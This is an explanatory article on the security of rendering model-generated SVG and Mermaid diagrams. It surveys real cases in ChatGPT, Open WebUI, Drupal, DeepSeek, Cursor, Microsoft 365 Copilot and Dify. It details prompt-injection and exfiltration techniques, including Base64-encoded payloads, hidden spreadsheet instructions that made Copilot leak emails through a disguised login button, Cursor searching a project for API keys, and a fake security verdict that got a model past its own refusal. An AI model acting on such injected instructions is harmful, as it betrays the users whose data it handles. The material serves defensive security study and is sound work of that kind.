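# Displaying AI-generated diagrams safely: SVG as an image or as live markup

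## How a model's reply becomes a diagram in the browser

Large language models can produce diagrams because some picture formats are written as text. When somebody asks a chat product for a diagram, the model often writes it in SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics), a format that describes a picture as shapes, or in Mermaid, a short language for flowcharts and similar diagrams that a program then converts to SVG. The chat page then displays the SVG in the user's browser. An SVG file can also contain scripts, links and references to files on other servers, and what these can do depends on how the product's developers chose to display the file. The browser may only draw the picture, or it may also run the file's scripts inside the user's logged-in account.

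### From the request to the reply

Suppose a student on a maths tutoring site types a request for a right triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5. The page sends the request to the company's server, which joins it to other text: the company's own instructions to the model, the conversation so far, perhaps the student's name and year group, perhaps a worksheet that the student has uploaded. The model takes in all of this as one run of text and writes a reply. The reply has a sentence or two of explanation and then something like this (minus a line of fixed boilerplate):

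```
<svg viewBox="0 0 200 160">
  <polygon points="20,140 180,140 20,20" fill="none" stroke="black"/>
  <text x="96" y="156">4</text>
  <text x="6" y="84">3</text>
  <text x="106" y="74">5</text>
</svg>
```

The polygon element lists the three corners, at a scale of 40 drawing units to one unit of length, and the text elements label the sides. At this stage, the markup is still only a string of characters in a message.

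Drawing by code suits maths teaching. Lee, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Visuals*, note that the practice sites Khan Academy and IXL already display problems and hints in SVG. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write code for the diagrams in Khan Academy hints for grades 1 to 3. In a separate call, the same model answered yes-or-no questions about each finished picture, such as whether it clearly showed seven rows of two circles. The generated diagrams passed 80% of the questions about meaning and 76% of those about layout, against 85% and 79% for Khan Academy's originals. When GPT-4o instead wrote a description for DALL-E 3, which generates pixels directly, the scores fell to 12% and 10%. The sample was small (five problems in each of five topics), the judging was unreliable enough that even the originals lost marks, and image generators have improved since early 2025. Still,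 such a wide gap helps explain the appeal of code.

### The page the drawing lands in

A browser reads a page's HTML, the markup language of the web, and builds a tree called the Document Object Model (DOM). Each element becomes an object in the tree, with the elements inside it as its branches. The conversation, the box where the student types and the menu that leads to the account settings are all part of the same tree.

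When the reply arrives, the page's own script adds it to the tree. If the script adds it as markup, the browser parses the SVG and the polygon becomes a node in the same tree as the account menu, whereas if the script adds it as text, the student sees angle brackets and coordinates. SVG's designers intended it to be used as markup within a page. W3C, the consortium that publishes web standards, describes SVG 2 as a language for two-dimensional graphics that authors can mix with HTML and make interactive with script. *Scripting and Interactivity*, a W3C chapter on SVG, covers drawings that respond to user actions.

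Script matters because browsers use a page's origin, which is the scheme, host and port of its web address, to decide what data the page may access. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* gives the example of two documents on the same host, one loaded over plain HTTP and the other over encrypted HTTPS. Their schemes and ports differ, so the browser stops the first from accessing the second's document tree. For the same reason, a script on a stranger's website cannot read the student's chats in another tab.

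The rule broadly allows one origin to send information to another but not to read what the other sends back. W3C explains that a ban on sending would also ban links between sites, which the web could not exist without.

Cross-site scripting (XSS) bypasses the origin rule. Attackers can normally run scripts only on sites they control. CS 161's *Cross-Site Scripting (XSS)*, a chapter of a university security textbook, explains that if they place a script in a page on someone else's site, the visitor's browser runs it with that site's origin. On the tutoring site, such a script could read the student's conversations, post messages in the student's name or change the account. In stored XSS, the site saves the script and serves it again. Chat products save conversations, and many let users share them, so a harmful reply can remain after the session ends and reach people who never chatted with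 the model.

A site can limit the damage from an injection with a Content Security Policy (CSP), a set of rules that the server sends to the browser with the page. The rules can restrict scripts to one trusted host, forbid scripts written directly in the markup, or limit which servers the page may load images from. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026) presents CSP as a second layer of defense, so developers still have to validate input and encode output carefully.

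### How an attacker gets into the reply

The student asked for a triangle and has no interest in attacking the tutoring site. The danger comes from prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is direct when the attacker types it into the chat and indirect when it arrives in material the model reads, such as a web page, an email or the uploaded worksheet. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, a survey of 105 studies, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) judge indirect injection the greater risk in practice because it can enter from so many outside sources. It also fits this setting better, since few students gain anything by attacking their own browser, while a stranger might gain a good deal by hiding instructions in white type in a shared revision guide.

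Filtering the instructions out is hard. Respan (2026), which sells testing tools for LLM applications, compares the model with older software. Databases can separate commands from values, and browsers can separate markup from text, so developers can mark untrusted material as data. A model instead receives the company's instructions, the student's question and the worksheet in a single stream, with no enforced boundary between them.

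PortSwigger's *Exploiting insecure output handling in LLMs*, a training exercise from a web security company, demonstrates the whole process on a mock online shop whose support chat uses a live model. The attacker posts a product review that contains markup. The review is harmless on the product page because the shop encodes it, replacing the characters that open a tag with codes that the browser displays as plain characters. When a customer asks the support chat about the product, the model looks up the reviews and repeats this one. The chat window doesn't encode the reply, so the browser treats the markup as part of the page. The markup opens the customer's own account page in a tiny frame and submits the form that deletes the account.

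The model flags a crude version of the review as suspicious and leaves the markup out of its reply. The attack succeeds once the attacker wraps the markup in a fake security verdict that declares the review benign and adds a demand to reproduce the text word for word. PortSwigger also warns learners that they may have to rephrase their prompts, because the model's replies vary between attempts. Encoding on the product page, by contrast, works the same way however persuasive the review is. The shop was made vulnerable on purpose for teaching, so it doesn't show how common the flaw is. It does show that the flaw is in the chat window, which treats the attacker's text as live markup, while the product page displays the same text harmlessly.

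### Four effects an attacker may want

The attack on the shop both steered the model and ran code in the page. An attacker may also want to send private data out or deceive the reader. Real attacks tend to chain these effects, which makes them easy to confuse, but each can happen without the others.

A hidden line in a worksheet can steer the tutor into answering in French or no longer giving hints. With steering alone, the reply is ordinary prose, no script runs, no data leaves the site, and the student can see that something is wrong.

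A model's reply can contain a script even if no attacker has steered the model. A student who asks for a triangle with draggable corners is asking for a script, and the model may correctly supply one. If the page runs that script with the page's own privileges, the site is open to XSS, whether or not anybody has attacked it yet. PortSwigger's exercise begins by checking for this weakness. The learner sends the chat a single line of markup, and a dialog box appears. A hostile script can also do harm without stealing anything or misleading anyone. The one that deletes a customer's account sends no data to the attacker, and the customer sees only a small empty frame.

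An attacker can also exfiltrate data, or send it out, without using script. The programmer Simon Willison, who has collected dozens of cases, describes a common method that uses Markdown, the simple formatting notation in which most chat models write. The attacker tricks the model into including an image in its reply, with an address that points to the attacker's server and contains private data from the conversation. The browser requests the image as soon as the reply appears, without a click, and this request sends the data to the attacker. The origin rule doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to read anything from the student's page. If the image is a single transparent pixel, the reader sees nothing wrong.

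Willison names three conditions for such a vulnerability: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An AI tutor that has access to the student's name, reads uploaded worksheets and displays images from any server meets all three. A smaller leak can happen without an attacker. If the model's diagram loads a logo from another site, that site's server can record the student's network address and the time of the request.

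Deception is technically the simplest harm because it needs no code. A triangle wrongly labelled 3, 4 and 6 misleads a student equally whether an attacker chose the labels or the model made a mistake. A request for a password can also be plain text, and no data moves until the student types something.

The display method mainly affects whether a diagram can run script or send data out. It can't stop an attempt to steer the model, because that succeeds or fails on the server while the model reads its material, before the page has anything to display. It also can't prevent deception, because any method that shows the drawing accurately will also show any false labels in it.

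This division has exceptions on both sides. Markup with the powers of the page can cover the site's real login form with a forged one, which is more deceptive than a false label inside a picture. Data can also leak by routes unrelated to display, even before the browser has drawn anything. Willison reported in 2026 that Ayush Paul had found such a hole in the tool that Anthropic's model Claude uses to fetch web pages, which was meant to prevent exfiltration.

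### Why guidance treats the model as a stranger

The mistake in PortSwigger's chat window is what OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on application security, calls improper output handling. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines it as a failure to validate, sanitize and otherwise handle a model's output properly before other components receive it. One of its examples is JavaScript or Markdown that a model generates and a browser then interprets, which results in XSS. OWASP reasons that anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the output, so a program that acts on unchecked output gives them indirect access to whatever the program can do.

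The first recommendation is to "treat the model as any other user". Web developers have long known to encode a stranger's comment before putting it in a page. The output of the company's own model needs the same treatment, even when the model is following the company's instructions, because the worksheet may contain a stranger's words. Singh and colleagues similarly describe the model as a conduit, since an attacker can induce it to write the script and no longer has to inject the script directly. In its advice to the public, the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man singles out tools that preview generated HTML, and displaying a diagram inside a chat is similar.

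The category has fallen on OWASP's list of the ten main risks for LLM applications, from second in 2023 to fifth in 2025 and tenth in August 2026, according to Respan's comparison of the editions. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security-tool vendor Invicti, attributes the latest fall to other risks becoming more urgent, and says the entry has expanded. The entry now covers software that automatically fetches outside resources named in a model's output, as in the image leak Willison describes.

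A vote among practitioners accounts for three-quarters of the ranking, and a record of 6,639 classified incidents accounts for the rest. The ranking therefore reflects the concerns of the whole industry, much of which now runs agents with access to email and cloud accounts. It is a poor measure of the risk in a product that displays model-drawn diagrams.

The boundaries between OWASP's categories are more useful here than their order. As Respan summarizes them, prompt injection concerns what goes into the model, misinformation concerns output that is wrong, and improper output handling concerns output that another component uses unsafely. Steering is prompt injection and deception is largely misinformation, while running script and leaking data through an automatic image request are both improper output handling. Fixing the output handling therefore does not address the other two categories.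 Steve Wilson, who founded the list, argues in OWASP's 2026 announcement that security has to start from the assumption that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and put enforceable controls around what it can access and do.

### Five ways to display the drawing

OWASP's standard remedy for XSS is to encode the output. This works for prose, but if the SVG for a triangle is encoded, the student sees the block of code shown earlier instead of a picture. Some program has to interpret the SVG to draw the triangle, and the developer can only choose which program does this and what it is allowed to do. The same choice applies to Mermaid diagrams, because they are converted to SVG.

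- Live markup means that the page inserts the model's SVG into its own document tree, where the drawing has the powers of the page.
- Sanitized markup goes to the same place, but a program called a sanitizer first removes the parts it recognizes as dangerous.
- In image mode the page loads the SVG as it would load a photograph, and the browser displays it with no scripts and no outside files.
- A sandboxed frame is a separate document inside the page (an iframe), whose permissions the page restricts.
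- With rasterization on the server, the company converts the drawing to a grid of pixels, such as a PNG file, and sends the browser only that.

All five can put an identical triangle in front of the student, so nobody can tell them apart by looking at an honest drawing. The differences appear only when the file contains something besides shapes. A useful test diagram therefore starts from the 3-4-5 triangle and adds five things to it:

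- a script element, whose contents a browser can run as a program;
- an event handler, which is a line of script attached to the triangle itself and set to run when something happens, such as the drawing loading or the pointer passing over it;
- an image stored on an outside server, with the student's name written into its address;
- a link laid over one of the shapes, so that a click on the triangle leads to another site;
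- a line of text beneath the triangle that asks the student to enter a password to see the solution.

The script element and the event handler both test whether script can run, and the file includes both because a defence that checks for one can miss the other. The outside image tests whether data can leave without a click. The link works only if the student clicks it. It can serve both deception and exfiltration, because its address can carry the student's name, as the image's address does. No element tests steering, because a file like this one would normally exist only after the steering had worked. The password request is an ordinary text element, built the same way as the labels 3, 4 and 5.

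## Live SVG running as code in ChatGPT, Open WebUI and Drupal

Live markup is the riskiest of the five display methods and the easiest to adopt by accident, because a developer only has to put the model's text into the page without encoding it. Security researchers have found this mistake in ChatGPT, in Open WebUI (a chat interface that organizations run on their own servers) and in AI add-ons for Drupal, a free system for building websites. On a Drupal site, a reader's comment could steer the model into writing harmful code. In Open WebUI, the model drew a green circle as the user had asked, and the attacker typed in the harmful code.

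### ChatGPT drew code that it should have shown as text

Chat pages normally show any code in a reply as plain text inside a code block. In early 2025, ChatGPT did not always do this with SVG. Cyber Security News' *ChatGPT Vulnerability Malicious images* reports that the page drew the SVG when somebody reopened a saved chat or opened it through a public share link, and credits the discovery to a researcher known as zer0dac. The nonprofit MITRE lists the flaw as *CVE-2025-43714* (2025) in its public catalogue of software flaws. The entry covers ChatGPT up to 30 March 2025 but gives no date for a fix, so the flaw may have lasted longer.

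A chat page may use one piece of code to display a reply as it arrives and another to rebuild a saved conversation, which could explain the timing. The flaw appears if either skips the encoding. If ChatGPT worked this way, a developer who asked for a diagram and looked at the fresh reply would have seen a harmless code block. The 3-4-5 test diagram is therefore worth checking again after a reload and through a share link.

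Accounts differ on whether scripts could run. Cyber Security News and BeyondMachines' *Vulnerability in ChatGPT allowed for malicious SVG that is sent to victims* call the flaw stored XSS, which would mean an attacker's script could act in the victim's account. MITRE describes only HTML injection, in which an attacker can add elements to the page. Those elements may include a working script, or only shapes, text and links. For example, a CSP can block scripts written in the markup without affecting the rest of the drawing.

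The evidence favours the narrower reading. The two outlets list mostly visual harms: fake messages that link to malicious sites, and flashing graphics that could harm people with photosensitive epilepsy. BeyondMachines adds that an attacker might exploit unpatched browser flaws, but gives no example. Both outlets quote the same sentence about SVG files containing JavaScript, but only Cyber Security News explains that it comes from a report on a different platform. Cyber Security News also quotes a researcher who argues that visual manipulation is abuse "even without JavaScript execution capabilities". MITRE links to a write-up whose web address describes ChatGPT as a potential phishing vector via HTML injection.

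The best-supported conclusion is that an attacker could place deceptive graphics and links inside ChatGPT's own page. Nobody has publicly shown a script running there. The case is therefore evidence that the test diagram's link and password request would work, but not its script element or event handler. This is still a serious failure because a shared chat opens at ChatGPT's real address, so the false message appears on a site the reader has good reason to trust.

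CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, scored the flaw at 6.5 out of 10, or medium severity. It rated the possible harm to private data and the possible harm from altered content as low. It assumed the attack needs no action from the victim, which is odd because the flaw takes effect when somebody opens a chat. Counting that click would lower the score to 5.4 under the same formula.

OpenAI's first response, Cyber Security News reports, was to turn off link sharing, with a full fix still to come. This cut off the easiest route to other people. On its own, it would not have changed what users saw when they reopened their own chats. (A different attack on ChatGPT, in October 2026, also relied on share links.)

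### A green circle with something added

Script definitely ran in Open WebUI. Jakub Żoczek, of the security company Securitum, found the flaw, now catalogued as CVE-2026-45346, and Corgea's *Open WebUI Has Stored Cross-Site Scripting in SVG Renderer* reproduces the steps. The attacker logs in and asks the chat for a green circle in SVG. The model writes the code and the page draws the circle. Open WebUI lets users edit the code, so the attacker adds another element and saves. The page redraws the block, and a dialog box appears showing the site's domain, which proves that the script has the site's origin.

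The added element was an ordinary HTML image, placed after the closing SVG tag. Its address was broken, so the image failed to load and the browser ran the code in its event handler. This means the part of Open WebUI meant to draw SVG was inserting the entire contents of the code block into the page, whatever they were. A filter that searched the drawing for script elements would have missed this attack, because the code was in an event handler outside the drawing.

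The model received an innocent request and drew a correct circle, and the attacker wrote the harmful code by hand afterwards. The attack didn't involve prompt injection, so it would have worked even with a model that nobody could manipulate. If the server inspects each reply as it arrives from the model and then trusts the saved copy, an edit like Żoczek's gets through. The page therefore has to handle the code safely every time it displays it.

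MITRE's *Open WebUI* (2026), published on 15 May, lists versions before 0.6.31 as vulnerable and gives the flaw a severity score of 5.1. The attacker needs an ordinary account on the site. The score is lower than ChatGPT's, although Open WebUI's flaw certainly ran script and ChatGPT's probably did not. The two scores are a poor guide to which flaw was worse because they use different versions of the scoring system and different assumptions about what the victim must do.

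Open WebUI's developers fixed the problem nearly eight months before MITRE published the entry. The release notes for version 0.6.31, reproduced in gitea.alexlebens.dev's *Update ghcr.io/open-webui/open-webui Docker tag to v0.6.31* (2025), are dated 25 September 2025. The developers added DOMPurify, a widely used sanitizer, to clean SVG before display, though sanitizers have had failures of their own. OpenAI can change ChatGPT for everybody at once, but each organization that runs Open WebUI has to install the update itself. They had time to do so before the entry was published, but a school that ignored the update is still exposed, and anyone can now read the steps of the attack.

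### Drupal: instructions hidden in a site's own content

In Drupal's AI module, by contrast, the model generated the harmful markup. The module includes a chatbot that helps people use a Drupal website. Drupal's *AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026), security advisory SA-CONTRIB-2026-119, explains that the chatbot did not sufficiently clean certain structured results on sites with older agent setups. An attacker could plant instructions in the site's editorial content, and a chatbot that read them could produce an answer that ran script in the browser. The page made the same error of treating model output as its own markup, although the flaw was not specific to SVG.

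Drupal published the advisory on 2 September 2026 and rated the risk 10 out of 25, which it calls moderately critical. The attack is complex, works only in uncommon configurations and requires broad administrative permissions. Nobody had published a working exploit by then. Someone with those permissions can usually damage a site in simpler ways, so the advisory is better evidence that the route exists than that many sites were in danger.

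A flaw from two months earlier is more worrying. Drupal's *SA-CONTRIB-2026-076* (2026) concerns an add-on that sends a page, including readers' comments, to a model and asks for a report on how the page will fare in search engines. The add-on converts the reply to HTML and stores it for privileged users to view. It skipped Drupal's usual filters, so it was safe only if the model wrote nothing harmful. On a site with open comments, a stranger could post a comment telling the model to include a script in the report, and the script would run in an administrator's browser whenever they read it.

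Drupal has had this problem repeatedly. Drupal's *SA-CONTRIB-2025-119* (2025) had already reported in December 2025 that prompt injection through user-generated content could cause XSS in the main AI module. Digital Matters' *Drupal AI Module Advisories* (2026) counts eight more advisories for that module on 28 October 2026, five of them for XSS. The most severe flaw, scored 15 out of 25, was in the module's own service for preventing XSS, which did not check Markdown links properly. An attacker needed no login and the default setup was vulnerable, though again nobody had published an exploit. A total of 27,603 sites reported using the module. Sites still on version 1.3 that had installed September's fix got no patch in October, because Drupal had stopped supporting that version.

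Some of these advisories may reflect closer inspection. But the October fixes addressed three more ways for model output to become active content: Markdown links, HTML rendering, and the attributes of a library that adds interactive behaviour to pages. Developers who allow rich output have to find all such ways.

### The disguised script in DeepSeek

In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) use the name LLM2XSS for attacks in which a model writes or passes on harmful markup and an ordinary XSS flaw then runs it. They do not test such an attack themselves, but cite a flaw that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found in DeepSeek's chat site in 2024 and described in Embrace The Red's *DeepSeek AI*.

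Rehberger began by asking DeepSeek for a bullet list of XSS test strings, and the page ran one of them instead of displaying it. This attacked only Rehberger's own account, so Rehberger next needed a way to get a stranger's text to the model. DeepSeek let users upload documents for analysis, so Rehberger put an instruction in a text file that a victim might upload.

The file contained the harmful markup in Base64, a reversible encoding that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols, along with instructions for the model to decode the string and reply with only the result. Rehberger encoded the markup because website filters often block recognizable attack code and models often refuse to repeat it. An upload filter can't match the encoded string to familiar attack code, and the model decodes it after the filter has run. The instructions also prohibited a code block, which would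 have displayed the markup as harmless text.

The decoded markup was a frame whose address contained a script. On DeepSeek's page, the script could read the session token, a string the browser stores to show the user is logged in. Rehberger had found that an attacker could take over the account with the token alone. The demonstration only displayed the token in a dialog, but Rehberger notes that code to send it to another server would be easy to add. DeepSeek fixed the flaw a day after the report.

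Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian class this as reflected XSS, in which the script runs immediately in the response without the site having to save it. They add that a saved chat history could turn the same reply into stored XSS.

### What stricter instructions did not stop

One defense is prompt hardening, which means giving the model stricter instructions. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian suggest a rule against HTML and JavaScript to counter LLM2XSS. A product that draws diagrams in SVG can hardly adopt a blanket ban on markup, because SVG is markup too. A narrower ban on scripts inside drawings would rely on the model to identify what counts as a script.

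They did test hardening against a related attack, server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a company's server to fetch an internal address that outsiders cannot reach. The assistant on their mock ticket site could fetch web addresses. The hardened instructions listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. This stopped every attack that came directly through the chat, on all seven models.

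The stricter instructions did not stop an attack on Llama 3.3 70B from a planted review, which claimed that the site had extended its list of permitted addresses. When an innocent user asked what people thought of a concert, the model fetched the forbidden address in all ten trials, compared with six without the stricter instructions. GPT-oss 120B went from five trials to none. The other five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, resisted the review with or without the stricter instructions.

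The ten trials were not independent because they took place in a single conversation, so Llama's rise from six to ten deserves little weight. The failure itself is harder to dismiss, since the model acted on a stranger's review over the site's own instructions. The tests date from April 2026, and newer models may well do better, but the result would still depend on which model a company uses. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian therefore treat hardening as a guardrail and, like OWASP, rely mainly on the application to handle the output safely. Hardening would not have prevented the Open WebUI attack, because the attacker wrote the code without the model's help.

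### How a saved chat puts other people at risk

If a product lets people save and share chats, a user can prepare a chat containing harmful code and then get someone else to open it. The user can retry until the model produces the code, or edit the code by hand.

Quarkslab, a security company, did this to a client's live product and later rebuilt the attack in a mock medical assistant. Using an ordinary account, the testers asked the chatbot a health question and told it to end its answer with a frame that contained a script. The script ran, but only in their own conversation. The product had no share button, but each conversation had a predictable address, and the server never checked whether the person opening it owned the conversation, so the testers could send the address to an administrator. The script ran in the administrator's browser and stole their login cookie, which gave the testers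 control of the whole platform.

The attack gained more access because a browser runs a script with the permissions of whoever is viewing the page, regardless of the author's permissions. When an administrator opens a patient's chat, a script in it can therefore run with the administrator's permissions, without the administrator typing or approving anything.

| Case | Who supplied the harmful markup | Who was at risk |
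|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Whoever prepared the chat | Anyone who opened the shared chat |
| Open WebUI | A user, by editing the model's drawing | Anyone who opened the shared thread |
| Drupal chatbot | The model, steered by editorial content | People using the chatbot |
| Drupal search report | The model, steered by content such as a comment | Privileged users who viewed the report |
| DeepSeek | The model, steered by an uploaded file | The person who uploaded the file |
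| Quarkslab's client | The model, at the attacker's own request | Anyone who opened the chat, including an administrator |

A teacher who opens a pupil's shared diagram is in the same position as the administrator Quarkslab describes, since the teacher's account may have access to a whole class's work. The pupil may not need to send a link. Quarkslab mentions administrators who review flagged conversations. Where staff do this, an attacker could write something alarming next to the diagram and wait for one of them to look.

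## Mermaid diagrams leaking data from Cursor and Microsoft 365 Copilot

An image or link inside a diagram can leak data without any script, just as a Markdown image can. Researchers demonstrated this in 2025 in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Both products displayed diagrams that the model wrote in Mermaid.

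### From Mermaid text to SVG

A Mermaid diagram starts as a few lines of text. This one describes a flowchart for a geometry problem:

```
graph TD
  A[Read the question] --> B[Draw the triangle]
  B --> C[Find the missing side]
```

The first line specifies a chart that runs from top to bottom. A, B and C name the boxes, the square brackets hold their labels, and the arrows connect them. The model writes only this text. Snyk's *More than flowcharts* (2026), a security company's review of diagram software, describes how the Mermaid library turns it into a diagram in the browser. The library converts the text into a set of boxes and connections, positions them, and writes SVG made of rectangles, text and paths. If the page allows interaction, the library also attaches links and click handlers. In Snyk's example, the page then inserts the SVG into its own document tree, so the diagram becomes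 live markup even though the model wrote no SVG.

Two features of the language matter for security. A label can contain HTML, which lets an author put bold text or a picture inside a box, and a click instruction can attach a web address or one of the page's own functions to a box. A setting called securityLevel controls both. Mermaid's documentation, which Snyk quotes, defines four values:

| Setting | HTML in labels | Click instructions |
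|---|---|---|
| strict (the default) | Appears as plain text | Off |
| antiscript | Works, apart from script elements | On |
| loose | Works | On |
| sandbox | The whole diagram sits in a sandboxed frame that cannot run JavaScript | May not work |

Snyk recommends strict or sandbox for diagrams from untrusted sources, which is sensible advice against scripts, but none of the four definitions covers requests to other servers. The antiscript setting does not remove an image in a label, because the image is HTML, not a script. A frame that cannot run JavaScript can still load images unless another rule, such as a CSP, forbids it. By its definition, the strict setting should show an image tag as plain text, but it is safer to check this than to trust the name. A developer can do so by putting the outside image from the 3-4-5 test diagram in a Mermaid label and watching for a request.

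### Cursor: private data in the address of a picture

Johann Rehberger, who found the DeepSeek flaw, noticed that Cursor's chat displayed Mermaid diagrams and asked it for one that contained an image from an outside server. Cursor requested the image. Rehberger then needed a way to get a stranger's instructions to the model. As Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE* recounts, Rehberger put them in a comment at the top of a tiny program that does nothing except print a greeting. The attack then ran as follows:

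1. The developer asks Cursor to explain the program.
2. The model reads the comment along with the code and follows it as an instruction.
3. The model collects the private data and writes a small flowchart. One of the labels is an image, and the image's address contains the data.
4. Cursor converts the flowchart to SVG and displays it.
5. To fill in the picture, Cursor requests the image from the attacker's server, which records the address.

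The developer has clicked nothing and Cursor has run no script from the diagram.

Rehberger gave Cursor's developers two demonstrations. In one, the image's address contained the "memories" that Cursor had stored about the user, which are notes the assistant keeps for later conversations. In the other, it contained API keys, the secret codes that let a program use an outside service. The model found the keys in a configuration file the user had not mentioned, by following injected instructions to search the project for them. Rehberger points out that the same method would work for anything else the assistant could bring into the conversation, such as Slack messages or support tickets.

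The theft is also harder to notice with a diagram than it was in some earlier image attacks. Chat replies usually appear word by word, so an attentive user might notice a long, odd URL being written out. Cursor's diagram appeared all at once, so the user had no chance to see the data before it was sent.

Cursor met all three conditions in Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025): it had access to private data, it read files from strangers, and its diagrams could contact any server.

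### Why Cursor needed a second fix

Rehberger reported the flaw on 30 June 2025. Cursor's developers resolved it a week later and released the fix in version 1.3 on 29 July. The public entry, MITRE's *Cursor's Mermaid Diagram Tool is Vulnerable to an Arbitrary Image Fetch* (2025), appeared on 1 August as CVE-2025-54132.

On 3 October a second entry appeared for what is plainly the same attack. GCVE's *CVE-2025-61589* (2025), a record in another public catalogue of flaws, lists every version up to 1.6 as vulnerable and version 1.7 as fixed. It cites "additional bypasses not covered in the initial fix", so version 1.3 had blocked only some of the ways a diagram could request an outside image. Anyone who updated in July remained exposed for about two months.

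The entry gives no details of the bypasses, but a later flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows how this kind of fix can be incomplete. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a Copilot feature that displayed HTML inside the chat. Microsoft's code removed image tags from the HTML, so Rehberger asked Copilot to write a page that used as many ways as possible to load something from another server. The one that worked was a style rule that set an external image as the page's background.

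A CSP was still an obstacle, because it limited which servers could supply images. But Copilot runs inside several Microsoft products, each with its own CSP, and the lists of permitted servers were long. Rehberger didn't have to search them for a gap, because the rules for fonts were even looser. A style rule can tell the browser to download a font, and the font's address can contain an email's contents, just as an image's address can.

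Copilot showed the code by default, so the browser loaded nothing until the user switched to the preview. Rehberger added a line to the injected instructions asking Copilot to show the preview, and it did so reliably. In the demonstration, the user opens a shared Word document and types "hi there" to Copilot, which finds an email and sends its contents out in the address of a font. Microsoft fixed this on 5 March 2026.

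In that case the developers had blocked the image tag, but they needed to block the request itself. Backgrounds and fonts cause the same kind of request, so a developer who blocks dangerous elements one by one has to think of them all. Image mode avoids the problem because the browser blocks every outside request from the SVG, whichever element causes it.

The public severity scores for Cursor's flaws vary widely. MITRE's record gives the original flaw 4.4 out of 10, while Intruder, a security company that tracks published flaws, lists it at 7.5. GCVE gives the second flaw 5.9. All three scores are based on high potential harm to private data and no action by the victim. They differ only in the difficulty of the attack and the access the attacker needs beforehand. The 5.9 seems closest to the real severity. The 4.4 is based on the attacker already having high privileges, which is hard to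 reconcile with a demonstration in which the attacker only had to get a file in front of the assistant. The 7.5 is based on the attack being easy, which is a slight overstatement because an injection doesn't always work.

CISA had recorded no exploitation of either flaw when the entries appeared. Microsoft also updated the copy of Mermaid in Visual Studio, its programming tool, to address the Cursor flaw, CVE-2025-54132, according to a Microsoft notice of 14 October that RedGem (2025) reproduces.

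### Copilot: a login button with emails in its link

The security researcher Adam Logue used a link instead of an image. Logue hid instructions in white text across several sheets of an Excel spreadsheet. Cybersecurity News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* reports that the attack began when a user asked Copilot to summarize the spreadsheet. The hidden text changed the task in stages, so that instead of writing a summary, Copilot searched the user's recent emails, encoded what it found, and drew a Mermaid diagram styled to look like a login button. The button linked to the attacker's server, with the encoded emails included in the address.

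The encoding was hexadecimal, or hex. Every character has a standard number, and hex writes that number in base 16, using the letters a to f for the values ten to fifteen. The letter m is number 109, which is six sixteens and thirteen, so it becomes 6d. The whole word "maths" becomes:

```
m   a   t   h   s
6d  61  74  68  73   ->   6d61746873
```

Hex is an encoding that anyone can easily reverse, not encryption. It is useful to an attacker because it contains only digits and six letters, while emails are full of spaces, quotation marks and line breaks that could break a web address or the diagram's syntax. Hex doubles the length of the text, and Logue had Copilot split the result into short lines so that Mermaid would accept it.

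Cursor's diagrams could load outside images and so leaked data immediately, whereas Copilot's leaked it through a link that the user had to click. Logue draws this distinction in an account reported by Red Hot Cyber's *A serious bug in Microsoft 365 Copilot leads to data exfiltration* (2025). To give the user a reason to click, Logue used a login button, which office workers press many times a week without much thought.

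The attack worked without the user typing a password, because the user's click sent the emails to the attacker's server. BeyondMachines' *Microsoft 365 Copilot vulnerability enables data theft through malicious Mermaid diagrams* describes a frame that then briefly showed a picture of a Microsoft login page and vanished, while the attacker could recover the emails from the server's log. This disguised the theft, because to the user it would have looked like a login that failed to load.

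Logue reported the flaw on 15 August 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it by 26 September. daily.dev's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Arbitrary Data Exfiltration via Mermaid Diagrams*, a summary of Logue's post, explains that Microsoft removed the ability to interact with dynamic content in Mermaid diagrams. A diagram could still contain a drawing of a button, but pressing it no longer made the browser request the address behind it. Logue received no reward because Copilot was then outside the scope of Microsoft's bounty programme.

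This is a good fix because it doesn't depend on anybody spotting the attack. Even if the model follows the hidden text and the user believes the button is real, the emails don't leak. Legitimate diagrams lose their links too, but that seems a small loss in a chat window, where the model can put a link in the text next to the diagram.

### When a click runs script, and when a server does the drawing

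The click instruction can do more damage than it did in Copilot. A link's address normally leads to a page, but if it starts with `javascript:`, the browser runs the rest as JavaScript. If a page accepts such an address in a diagram, clicking the linked box runs the attacker's script with the page's origin.

Snyk found this in Dify, an open-source platform for building chatbots and other LLM applications. Dify's developers originally drew Mermaid diagrams with the sandbox setting, but it stopped them from customizing the diagrams' themes. They switched to the loose setting, which turned click instructions back on. They evidently knew about the danger, because they also wrote a filter to remove the JavaScript prefix from flowcharts.

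The filter had two gaps. Dify didn't apply it to other kinds of diagram, including Gantt charts (project timelines), where Mermaid also allows clicks. Even in flowcharts, it matched only one wording of the click instruction. Mermaid also accepts a version with an extra keyword, which Snyk used in its demonstration flowchart. The attacker in this scenario builds the chatbot. Dify lets users publish a bot and set its instructions, so an attacker could tell the model to answer every message with the same diagram and wait for visitors to click it. Dify's developers fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-21866, in version 1.11.2 by changing one word in the configuration from loose to strict.

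Both Dify and Copilot became safer by giving up clickable diagrams. For products that need them, Snyk suggests sanitizing the diagram's text before conversion and the SVG afterwards, with a CSP that blocks `javascript:` URLs in case both fail. Filters on the text alone have a poor record. PlantUML, another diagram language, had a filter that searched for the same prefix, and Snyk bypassed it by writing one letter as a numeric code. PlantUML's developers gave up on repairing the filter and disabled SVG output for the affected diagram type.

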